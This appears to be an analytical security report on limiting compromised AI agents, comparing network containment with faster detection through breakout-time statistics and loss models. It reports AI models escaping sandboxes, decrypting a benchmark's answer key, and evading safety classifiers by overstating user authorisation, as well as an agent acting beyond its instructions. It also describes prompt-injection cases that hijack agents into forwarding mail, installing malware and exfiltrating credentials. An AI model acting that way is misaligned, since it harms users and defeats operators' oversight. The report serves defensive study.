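# Limiting a compromised AI agent: containment by design versus faster detection

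## What a compromised agent is, and the two ways to limit it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, call services and act over many steps without a person directing each one. Companies use agents to write software, sort email, answer customers and investigate faults, which requires access to files, accounts and internal systems. An agent is compromised when its actions no longer follow the instructions of its operator, the person or organisation that runs it. An attacker may have taken it over, it may have been misled by text it read, or the model may have used a forbidden method to reach its goal.

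An operator can limit the harm in two ways. Containment restricts what the agent can reach or do, and software outside the model enforces the restriction before anything goes wrong. Detection means noticing a problem from logs, network traffic or the agent's outputs. A person or a program then has to stop the agent. Containment makes the agent less useful, because an agent with little access can't do much. Detection takes time, and the agent can do harm before it is stopped.

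### Three sources of compromise

In *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering account, Claude developer Anthropic traces the security risks of its agents to outside attackers, users and the model itself.

Outside attackers can target the software that runs the agent, as they would any other program. They can also use prompt injection, which means placing text in the agent's input to make it follow their instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives a simple example (a system card is a developer's published report of a model's test results). An attacker sends an email with hidden text asking the reader to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack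 works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

This happens outside laboratories too. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Another firm, Forever Security, says it found a planted AGENTS.md file, which coding agents read as standing instructions, in a customer's downloads folder. The text looked like engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens. The firm could not establish how the file got there and assumes a browser picked it up from a compromised website. Its researchers then reproduced the hijack on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude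 Code, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*.

Users can compromise an agent through malice or carelessness, for example by asking it to get round a check that annoys them or to run a destructive command they don't understand. They can also pass on an attacker's instructions without knowing it. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like routine setup work, and the colleague ran it in Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction to read the file holding the colleague's Amazon cloud credentials, encode it and send it to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences compare an action with what the user wants, and there was no mismatch to detect because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic says a human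 contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

The third source needs no attacker and no bad request. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox (an execution environment that separates the agent's code from the machine and network around it) to finish a task, search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise a benchmark and decrypt its answer key. Training can teach such habits by accident. Some of the practice environments for Mythos 5.1 rewarded guessing credentials, and related cheating then appeared in environments the model had not trained on. In internal use, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and served the user's task each time. Even at such a low rate, software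 that acts millions of times could do this hundreds of times. It's also unclear whether better models will lower the rate, because they make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ones nobody thought to write down.

### One intrusion from start to finish

Suppose a retailer has 40 internal services, including an order database, a payment system, payroll, source code and staff email. It runs a support agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and drafts refunds for staff to approve or reject. The job needs three of the 40 services: the message inbox, the order database and the refund queue. The agent also has a code tool for opening spreadsheets and documents that customers attach. The retailer hasn't restricted the network yet, so the machine running the agent can connect to all 40 services and to the internet.

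An agent reads a message whose attachment contains instructions from an attacker, and follows them. The attacker now has first access, which here means control of a program that runs inside the company and holds valid credentials. As instructed, the agent uses its code tool to try the other services one by one, finds a password that someone left in a shared configuration file, and uses it to log in to the payroll system. Moving from the first compromised system to others in the same network is called lateral movement, and the time from first access to the first such move is the breakout time. The agent then copies the payroll records and sends them to an outside server. This kind of theft is called exfiltration, and any traffic that leaves the agent's environment for other systems or the internet is called egress.

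The response time runs from the first hostile act until it is stopped, and covers detection, decision and action. The company loses very little if it notices the connection attempts and shuts the agent down before the payroll login, but if it notices a day later, the records are gone. The blast radius is the same in both cases because it includes everything that a compromise of this agent *could* damage or disclose. Here, that means anything on 40 services that the agent's credentials, or credentials it might find, will open.

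Containment would have interrupted the same attack at a different point. Segmentation divides a network so that systems can connect only where a rule allows it, and microsegmentation does this for individual workloads, such as this agent. Under a default-deny rule set, the network refuses every connection that no rule explicitly permits. An allowlist is the list of permitted destinations or actions. With an allowlist of three services, the agent would still have followed the malicious paragraph, but its connection to payroll and its upload would both have failed. A task's isolation boundary is the full set of limits on its network access, files, credentials, shared storage and lifetime.

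### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. The simplest way to combine them is a product:

expected loss = p × D

where p is the probability of a compromise over some period and D is the damage that follows from one.

Model training lowers p by affecting what the agent tends to do. So do system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and classifiers that look for injected text before the model acts on it. Containment lowers D by removing the agent's access to systems, files and credentials. Detection also mostly lowers D, but it does so by shortening the time the agent can use its access, without reducing that access.

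Anthropic says p has fallen steadily while D keeps growing. A year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but it now routinely grants that access because its developers get more done. That is a commercial judgement by a company that sells agents, but others surely face the same pressure to give an agent more access as it becomes more useful.

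Human supervision has proved weaker in practice than in theory. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each risky step. They approved about 93% of the requests and gave each one less attention the more they saw. Anthropic has since built an automatic mode in which a classifier makes these decisions. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but lets through roughly 17% of actions that overstep the agent's task.

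The strongest argument for containment is that it works even when nobody knows the cause of the compromise. If a credential never enters the agent's environment, the agent can't leak it, whether the cause is a planted email, a tricked employee or the model's own ingenuity. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the attack in the phishing exercise, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials outside the files the agent could reach. The drawback is that containment makes the agent less useful. Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat product inside a temporary container with no access to the user's files. Anthropic calls the blast radius minimal, and accepts that this also limits what Claude can do there.

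### How often prompt injection succeeds

The published rates don't support the idea that p is close enough to zero for limiting a compromised agent to matter little. They vary so widely with the test that any single figure would be misleading.

The broadest public evidence comes from a three-week contest run by the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote it up with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. According to Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised*, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

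Newer models do better. Anthropic published the table's rates for Opus 4.7 in May 2026 and those for the other models in the September system card. Probes are classifiers that inspect incoming text for injections.

| Test | Model | Attacker's tries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan agent red-teaming benchmark | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | about 0.1% |
| Same | Claude Opus 4.7 | 100, adaptive | 5–6% |
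| Gray Swan indirect-injection benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Same | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 1.0% |
| Same | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 4.8% |
| Same | Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best non-Claude model | 15 | 9.2% |
| Coding tasks, stronger adaptive attacker | Claude Fable 5.1, no probes | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of tries |
| Same | Claude Fable 5.1, with probes | 200 per scenario | 12.80% of tries |
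| Browser tasks, all safeguards on | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 per scenario | 0 of 110 scenarios |

Attacks on most of the other companies' models succeeded within 15 tries between 24% and 53% of the time. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to its *Announcements* page, so the September rates are one release out of date.

The chance of success over repeated tries matters more than the single-try figure. If every try succeeded independently with probability p, an attacker with n tries would get through at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 100, that is 9.5%. The reported 5–6% for Opus 4.7 is lower, partly perhaps because of rounding, and partly because successes tend to cluster in scenarios that are easy to attack, while attacks in others almost never work. An attacker who finds an easy scenario can use it again.

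The choice of test matters at least as much. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's July figure for Opus 5, a rate of 2.0% within 15 tries. By September, the figure for the same model was 4.8% on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

The 56.87% figure needs careful interpretation because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios used to score it. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the target deployment and risk detection with each attempt. Every successful attack also went through Opus 4.8, an older model to which Fable 5.1's safety classifiers send requests that look like hacking. No attack worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But a company that deploys the product gets both models, so an attacker can succeed by compromising only the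 weaker one.

The browser result is the strongest case for optimism. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a similar result for Opus 5, with zero successful attacks across 129 scenarios, but notes that OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anyone sizing a deployment should read these results as good news about known attacks.

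The attacks in the September test came from sessions against an older model, Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the newer safeguards. Even if the result is taken at face value, zero successes in 110 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of nearly 3%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb.

Training on more attacks doesn't always protect a model better. Developers harden a model by attacking it automatically, collecting the injections that work and retraining on them. Researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH compared two such attack tools on one small model, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). Attacks succeeded in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks after the model was retrained on 7,132 working attacks from one tool, but in at most 11 after it was retrained on 4,282 from the other. This is probably because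 the tools kept rewording a few tricks. The test was small, but the pattern held in three of four setups. The researchers' own method did much better, but attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of those 40 tasks.

So for a single model, Fable 5.1, the measured p ranges from zero to more than one half, depending on the attacker and the safeguards. An operator can't know in advance which attacker will turn up. D is easier to estimate, because much of it follows from a list of connections and credentials that the operator controls. This is the practical reason to "assume breach", a principle that Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) takes from network security. Under this principle, operators design the system as if an intruder were already inside and limit permissions to what each task needs.

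### Sizing the support agent

In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, assesses an agent by asking four questions: what untrusted content it takes in, what it can do and on whose behalf, how large its blast radius is, and what the operator can observe. His example is an agent that helps with technical incidents at Anthropic. It read only internal logs and chat, could write only new documents and messages, and at worst could have posted mildly sensitive log lines in a restricted channel. Every action went into the company's central security log.

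The retailer's support agent does worse on the first question because everything it reads comes from strangers, who can write as often as they like. It is meant only to read orders and draft refunds, and a person decides on each refund. This matches Clinton's advice to let agents that handle untrusted text prepare drafts and leave the sending to people. But that review covers only refunds, not the code tool or the open network, which put 37 services that the job doesn't need inside the blast radius.

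Those 37 should be included even though the agent has never tried to open them. In November 2025 Anthropic moved its incident agent to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause, noticed that no human had arrived yet, and asked another agent over the company chat to write the fix. Nobody had told it to do this. A person reviewed the change before it went live, and it caused no harm. Clinton concludes that operators should limit access and actions regardless of what they believe the current model can do.

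## How fast intruders move and how fast defenders respond

If the retailer relies on detection, its staff have to stop the hijacked support agent before the payroll login, or at least before the upload finishes. Security companies have timed intrusions and responses for years, but nearly always with people breaking into company networks. Their figures are a reasonable starting point for agents, but they're easy to misread because each company starts and stops timing at different events.

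### Breakout time

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the average breakout time of criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. It also reports an intrusion in which data began to leave within four minutes of first access. The company describes the average as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies that breakout time fell by about 40%, from about 48 minutes.

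The average shows roughly how long a defender has to confine an intrusion to one machine, but not when harm begins. Intruders who find what they want on the first machine can steal it without moving to another. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has seen spies do this on routers and other network devices, where they read passwords and data passing through without needing to go deeper into the network (Kutscher 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

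The 29 minutes is also a mean from one company's cases. Most intrusions might take about half an hour, or a good share might take two minutes while a few take several hours. A defender who needs 15 minutes to respond would want to know how many intruders are faster than that, which the mean doesn't show. The mean also leaves out intrusions that defenders stopped on the first machine, because those have no breakout time.

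The 29-minute average is for criminal intrusions into companies, which differ from a hijacked agent in ways that matter later. CrowdStrike also found attackers planting malicious prompts in AI tools at more than 90 organisations, to generate commands that steal credentials and cryptocurrency, but the average doesn't measure those attacks.

ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026) gives similar figures for the same interval in its own customers' incidents. The average fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 34 in 2025. Over the same period, the fastest breakout fell from 27 minutes to 4, and the fastest data theft from almost four and a half hours to 6 minutes. The acceleration is more likely to be real because two sets of customers show roughly the same trend, but both companies sell faster response and benefit from alarming figures. The fastest cases deserve less weight than the averages,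 since a single unusual intrusion can set a record.

### Data theft and dwell time

Palo Alto Networks measures the time from first compromise to confirmed data theft, which is closer to what the retailer cares about. Its incident-response team, Unit 42, handled more than 750 major incidents in 2025. According to the company's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes in 2024. Its *2025 Unit 42 Incident Response Report* (2025) described the 2024 pace as three times faster than in 2021.

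In 2025, 22% of incidents reached data theft within an hour, so the 72 minutes that Palo Alto Networks gave for "the fastest cases" when announcing the new report must be close to the slow end of the fastest quarter. The share within an hour had been 19% in 2024, a rise of three percentage points in the same data that show a fourfold increase in speed. Few thefts in 2024 took between one and five hours, so a small shift towards fast attacks was enough to lower that limit by three and a half hours. The median theft in 2025 took two days.

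The median time from the start of a compromise to its discovery, called dwell time, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

| Source | Clock runs from first compromise to | Statistic | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Move to another system | Average | about 48 minutes | 29 minutes |
| ReliaQuest | Move to another system | Average | 48 minutes | 34 minutes |
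| Palo Alto Networks | Confirmed data theft | Fastest quarter | 285 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Mandiant | Discovery | Median | 11 days | 14 days |

Victims took longer to notice intruders even though intruders got faster, mostly because of the mix of cases. Mandiant investigated many incidents involving spies and North Korean IT workers hired under false identities, and both groups try to stay hidden for as long as possible. Their median dwell time was 122 days. Criminals who want a ransom are less patient and usually announce themselves in the end.

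The companies also see different victims. Palo Alto Networks counts only incidents that escalated until the victim's security team called for help, which leaves out those the team resolved quickly by itself. Subtracting one row of the table from another would therefore be a mistake. Still, the medians of two days to theft and two weeks to discovery suggest that many victims find out well after their data is stolen.

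Criminal groups often split the work, with one group breaking in and another carrying out the ransomware attack or theft. Mandiant also found that the median time between first access and the hand-off to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. An alert that looks like routine malware may therefore be the start of a serious attack, and no person could review it before the hand-off.

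### Attacks run by AI

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks both say AI is partly responsible for the acceleration. Mandiant is more sceptical and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and system failures. In two documented cases, however, a model seems to have done much of the intruder's work. Attackers ran the model from outside in both cases, whereas the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an evaluation.

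The earlier case is GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a Chinese state-sponsored group that it caught using Claude Code in mid-September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, with people choosing targets and approving important steps. Outside security specialists have doubted that estimate, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

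Anthropic gives no breakout time for any victim, but it gives typical durations for two stages. Finding a weakness and exploiting it took Claude one to four hours and a human operator two to ten minutes. Extracting and sorting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. Both stages are slow compared with a 29-minute breakout. But using Claude let the group attack many targets at once with very little human labour, at a peak rate of several operations per second. Claude also invented results, such as credentials that did not work, which slowed the group down because the operators had to check its claims.

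The later case, an intrusion that the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026, began in marimo, a programming notebook with a known flaw, on a machine that anyone could reach from the internet. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) gives the timeline.

| Time since entry | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Connected to the notebook's terminal |
| 30 seconds | Began searching the machine for credentials |
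| 62 min 47 s | First used a stolen Amazon cloud key |
| 63 min 8 s | Requested a login key from the cloud account's store of secrets |
| 66 min 46 s | Logged in to a gateway server with that key |
| 68 min 39 s | Sent the last command, which copied tables from an internal database |

Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but his timeline adds up to almost 69 minutes. More than nine-tenths of that time passed between the start of the credential search and the first use of a stolen key. Clark suggests that the attacker was moving the credentials from one set of tools to another during that gap. The breakout time, measured from entry to the login on the gateway server, was about 67 minutes, more than twice CrowdStrike's average. After that login, the intruder needed only 113 seconds to copy the database, so a defender watching for lateral movement would have had less than two minutes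 to respond.

The intruder also spread 12 requests to the cloud account over 11 internet addresses in 22 seconds, so a rule that counts suspicious requests per address would probably have missed them. The evidence that a language model was in charge is indirect but fairly good. The commands included a planning note in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do". The intruder also requested a table whose name it had guessed from the kind of application the database seemed to serve, and reused passwords from the output of earlier commands. Clark accepts that a well-made script could also reuse passwords like this, but argues that neither a script nor a person typing would explain all the signs together. His evidence comes from the last phase, and it doesn't establish whether a person or a program caused the long pause before that phase.

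Laboratory tests show more clearly what a model can do alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with four subnets and about 20 machines. The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In later results, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and both came close to completing the full simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

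These tests had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model could scan every machine without consequence. AISI also gave the model its initial access to the network. Each run was limited to a number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), up to 100 million, rather than to a length of time. A completed run therefore shows that a model can carry out the attack but gives little indication of how long it would take. The results don't show that these models could beat a competent security team, but companies probably can't count on attackers' models getting lost halfway through a network.

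The Decoder adds that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, performs about as well in the simulation as Claude Opus 4.5, which puts open models about seven months behind closed ones. Anthropic was able to ban GTG-1002's accounts, but that response wouldn't work against an attacker who runs a downloaded model, because there is no account to ban.

### What response time consists of

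Response time is the sum of five delays:

response time = log delay + alert + triage + decision + action

Log delay is how long the record of an event takes to reach the system that checks it. The alert comes when a rule, a classifier or a person flags something suspicious in the records. During triage, someone works out whether the alert is real, and then someone with the authority decides what to stop. Action means cancelling credentials, cutting off a machine or ending the agent's process.

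Security companies mostly publish totals, so there are good figures for some combinations of these delays but hardly any for each delay alone. Log delay seems to be the least measured, though it can be decisive. If a company's logs arrive in batches once a minute, an intruder who breaks out in 27 seconds may have finished before the first record arrives. Companies can also delete logs too soon. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, malware that hides on network devices, intruders stayed for an average of 393 days, according to Mandiant, while companies commonly keep logs for 90 days.

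Dwell time includes both the log delay and the time to the first alert, and Mandiant's 14 days is the best available figure for the two combined. That alert often doesn't come from the victim's own monitoring. In 2025, organisations discovered the intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%. Ransomware attackers, who want to be paid, told the victim in 44% of their cases.

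There are known causes of delay in triage and decision, but no figures for how long these stages take. Unit 42's investigators needed evidence from at least two separate sources in 87% of incidents, and from as many as ten in complex ones. Palo Alto Networks says that having to piece attacks together this way consistently slowed detection. It blames late containment on manual checks and on unclear ownership, meaning that nobody knew who was allowed to disconnect a system. Unclear ownership costs nothing to fix in advance, and it could easily waste more time than a slow log pipeline.

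ReliaQuest's *Threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* (2026) reports that organisations using AI and automation can contain a threat in 4 minutes, against 16 hours by hand. The announcement first describes the 16 hours as an upper limit and later as an average. It also doesn't define when the clock starts, and if it starts at the alert, the total omits the time before the alert, which is the longest delay. For 2024, ReliaQuest gave figures of 3 minutes with automation and 6.3 hours without. The manual figure rose to two and a half times that length in a single year, probably because of a change in customers or counting rather than slower response. The gap between minutes and hours is still too large for these problems to explain away. But automated response probably handles the clearer cases, so a company that buys it shouldn't expect 4 minutes every time.

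Defenders also have a traditional target, the 1-10-60 rule. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) explains it as one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to remedy it. These are goals, not measurements. Even a team that met them could be too slow to stop an average criminal, who moves to other systems after 29 minutes. Against the Sysdig intruder, the result would depend on whether the 60 minutes include detection and investigation. If they do, the team could cancel the stolen keys about three minutes before anyone used them. If they don't, the response would take 71 minutes and the database would already be gone.

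### Why breakout time can be zero for an agent

Breakout time is a useful measure for human intruders because they usually get into one laptop or web server first, then have to find passwords and other machines before they reach anything valuable. An agent may already have access to something valuable. The retailer's support agent can read the order database because its job requires it, so an attacker who takes over the agent can read it too. The breakout time for that database is zero, and there is no lateral movement for a defender to notice.

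Payroll is different, since the agent has to find a password first. So an agent's breakout time depends on the target. It is almost zero for the systems its operator connected it to and longer for everything else, though it could still be short on an unrestricted network. At one attempt per second, the agent could try all 37 services that its job doesn't need in 37 seconds.

Human intruders also increasingly start with broad access. *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026) reports that 47% of the incidents ReliaQuest investigated began with high-privilege access. Unit 42 examined more than 680,000 users, roles and services in companies' cloud accounts and found that 99% had more permissions than they needed, including some unused for 60 days or more. An operator who gives an agent one of these existing accounts also gives it those permissions, including any that have been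 forgotten.

Detection becomes harder for the same reason. CrowdStrike found no malware in 82% of its detections in 2025, because intruders used valid credentials and approved connections that blended into normal activity. A hijacked agent blends in even better, since it normally does this work on the same machine and under the same account. The support agent looks up orders all day, so a monitor would have to detect that it was looking up too many, looking up orders no customer had asked about, or sending the results somewhere new.

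Even when breakout time is zero, some damage takes time. Copying millions of orders takes longer than copying ten, and a refund that still needs approval hasn't cost anything yet. For an agent, the time that matters is between the first hostile act and the first one that nobody can undo. If the agent can send email, the first irreversible act may be a single message, and none of the averages above would give the retailer's staff time to stop it.

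## When containment limits more damage than faster detection

An operator with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on barriers and how much on a quicker response. The security writer Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, proposed a rule that measures both in time:

P > D + R

P is how long a barrier holds up an attacker, D is how long detection takes (not the damage D of the expected-loss formula), and R is how long the reaction takes. D + R is the response time, and a barrier is good enough if it holds for longer than that. Schwartau explains in a later article that the strength of a bank vault is likewise measured in time, by how long a cutting torch of a given temperature needs to burn through the wall.

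He doubts that anyone can give such a figure for a computer network. New flaws appear daily, administrators turn controls off for maintenance and forget to restore them, and a test of the defences is valid only at the moment it is run. He therefore sets P to zero, so the exposure time is E = D + R. His example is a jeweller's window that breaks at one blow. The alarm goes off within a second and the police take about two minutes, so the thieves have 121 seconds. For a company network he allows 10 seconds for detection, 2 minutes to notify someone, 5 minutes for that person to reach a computer and 2 minutes for the fix. The company then has to estimate what an intruder with unlimited access could do in 9 minutes and 10 seconds.

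Schwartau wants defenders to speed up detection and reaction so that they can "rely less on the unmeasurable protection process". That advice fits an agent less well. If a default-deny rule blocks the retailer's support agent from payroll, the rule either holds for the whole attack or contains a mistake that lets the agent through at once. A probability of failure therefore describes such a boundary better than a holding time does. The exposure formula also assumes that the intruder has unlimited access, which containment is meant to remove.

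### How fast a worm quarantine has to be

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, simulated how quickly defenders must react to a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. They based the simulation on Code-Red, which infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours in July 2001. Each infected machine in the simulation tried ten random internet addresses a second. The researchers counted a defence as completely successful if, with 95% certainty, it kept infections to 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

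The paper compares blacklisting, which blocks all traffic from a machine known to carry the worm, with content filtering, which blocks the worm's code whichever machine sends it. It calls both containment, but neither starts until someone has detected the worm, so both are forms of detection and response.

Blacklisting worked only with a reaction time under 20 minutes. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, an infected machine finds a victim about once in 11,900 tries, which takes about 20 minutes at ten tries a second. A slower defence lets each infected machine infect another before anyone blocks it. Content filtering worked with a reaction time of up to 2 hours because one captured copy is enough to block all the others.

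Faster worms left defenders much less time. To keep infections to 10% when a worm made 100 tries a second, defenders had to react within 3 minutes if they used blacklisting, or within 18 minutes if they used filtering. At 1,000 tries a second, even filtering had to start within 2 minutes.

These figures assume that the whole internet takes part. When only the 100 largest networks filtered traffic, they covered 99.7% of the routes between networks and 98.9% of those between vulnerable machines. Even so, a worm making 100 tries a second infected at least 18% of the vulnerable machines, however fast the defenders reacted, because it kept finding the unfiltered routes. A single hijacked agent doesn't multiply, so the 18% doesn't apply to it, but a fast response is still limited because it can't stop an attack that nobody notices.

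### A loss model

A simple calculation can compare the two approaches. Its numbers are illustrative except for the 29 minutes, which is the average breakout time CrowdStrike measured for criminal intrusions in 2025.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m | Average breakout time | 29 minutes |
| s | Average response time, for attacks that someone notices | 10 minutes |
| r | Share of attacks that someone notices | 0.9 |
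| q | Probability that the boundary fails during an attack | 0.05 |
| v | Share of the flat network's exposure that the agent can still reach when the boundary holds | 0.1 |

A flat network, like the retailer's, has no segmentation, and its total exposure is set to 1. An operator can estimate v by listing the systems that the remaining connections reach. Each system needs to be weighted by the harm it could cause, because the retailer's order database may be worth more than ten of its other services. Clinton's quick measure of blast radius does this by multiplying scope by severity.

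For detection, suppose that breakout and response times both follow an exponential distribution. This means that the chance of the event in the next minute stays the same however long everyone has already waited. Breakouts then happen at a rate of 1/m and responses at a rate of 1/s, and the probability that the response comes first is

(1/s) ÷ (1/s + 1/m) = m/(m + s)

With 29 and 10 minutes, that is 29/39, or about 74%. If a response in time prevents all loss and a late or missing one prevents none, the expected loss is

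loss with detection = 1 − r·m/(m + s) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.33

With containment, the attacker gets everything if the boundary fails and the share v if it holds:

loss with containment = q + (1 − q)v = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145

So the boundary loses less than half as much as the 10-minute response. To match the boundary, the defenders would have to respond in about 1.5 minutes on average. If they noticed fewer than 85.5% of attacks, no response would be fast enough, because even an instant one loses 1 − r. At ReliaQuest's response times, the loss would be 0.21 with automation (4 minutes) and 0.97 by hand (16 hours).

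The boundary's advantage depends on its being reliable. If q rises above about 0.26, the 10-minute response does better.

An operator can also use containment and detection together. If they fail independently, the loss is (1 − q)v plus q times the loss with detection, or about 0.11. Of that, 0.095 comes from what the agent can reach through its permitted connections when the boundary holds.

To convert these shares into money, suppose the retailer has a 2% chance of compromise each year and its flat network exposes $5 million. The expected loss with no defence is then $100,000 a year. Adding the boundary to an existing 10-minute response saves about $22,000 a year, while adding the response to an existing boundary saves only about $3,400. If the boundary prevents the agent from doing work worth more than $22,000 a year, the retailer is better off without the boundary. The formulas omit this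 lost work and the staff time spent on monitoring and false alarms.

### What changes without the assumptions

The result is quite sensitive to some of the assumptions. Each row of this table changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Loss with detection | Loss with containment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.145 |
| Breakout always takes 29 minutes, response always 10 | 0.10 | 0.145 |
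| Half of intruders average 2 minutes, half 56 | 0.54 | 0.145 |
| Breakout averages 1 minute | 0.92 | 0.145 |
| The share v is lost at once in either case | 0.40 | 0.145 |
| v = 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.335 |

**Exponential times.** If every intruder took exactly 29 minutes and every response exactly 10, the response would always finish first once someone noticed the attack, and faster detection would be the better choice. A mix of fast and slow intruders with the same 29-minute average raises the loss to 0.54.

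Little public data exists to settle which shape is right. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, searched a public database of 5,856 security incidents and found 1,795 that involved hacking or malware. Only 150 of those gave an exact time to discovery, and five gave an exact time to data theft. The average time to discovery was 198 days. Defenders discovered 23% of these attacks within 20 days, compared with about 10% under an exponential distribution with the same average. Some very slow discoveries pulled the average up. The data end in 2016 and cover discovery rather than breakout, so they are better evidence of how such times are likely to be distributed than of how long they are now.

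The formula counts any response before breakout as a complete success and any response after it as a complete failure. In practice, losses build up over time, and a late response still saves whatever the intruder hasn't yet copied or destroyed. The formula therefore makes detection look worse than it is, especially for large databases.

Assuming **no loss before breakout** favours detection, because an agent's breakout time is almost zero for the systems its operator connected it to. If the attacker takes the permitted share v immediately, the loss with detection rises to 0.40. Since v is then lost either way, the comparison depends only on the remaining share, where the boundary fails 5% of the time and the response fails 33%. Containment is therefore better whenever the boundary's failure rate, q, is below 0.33.

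If a hijacked agent needed only one minute to reach another system, instead of a human intruder's 29, a 10-minute response would lose 0.92, and defenders would have to respond in about 3 seconds to limit the damage as much as the boundary does. The formula for containment includes neither m nor s, which is the best reason to prefer a boundary as attackers get faster. But faster attackers may also be better at finding the boundary's flaws, which would raise q.

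Containment and monitoring may not fail independently, because a boundary can block the monitoring meant to back it up. Anthropic ran its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and customers' security teams found that their endpoint detection software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. If the response fails every time the boundary fails, monitoring adds no protection and using both loses 0.145.

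The comparison depends on knowing q, the rate at which the containment boundary fails, and there is no good public figure for it. In Anthropic's experience, widely used isolation software held up, while the allowlist proxy it had built itself failed. Without testing the boundary, the 5% figure is only a guess, and a higher one is warranted for home-made components.

### Detection of intent in the phishing exercise

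The share r depends on what the defender is looking for. In a phishing exercise in February 2026, 24 of 25 runs leaked cloud credentials. The malicious instructions came from the user, so in Anthropic's words there was "nothing anomalous for a classifier to catch". Even if the one unsuccessful run counts as a detection, r was 0.04, and an instant response would not have prevented the leaks in the other 96% of runs.

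Other kinds of detection had a better chance. A network monitor could have flagged an encoded upload to an unfamiliar address, whatever the user intended. The alert would probably have come too late to keep the credentials secret, but stolen credentials do no damage until someone uses them. The intruder in the Sysdig case waited about an hour before using a stolen cloud key, which would have been long enough to cancel it, but a defender can't count on such a delay.

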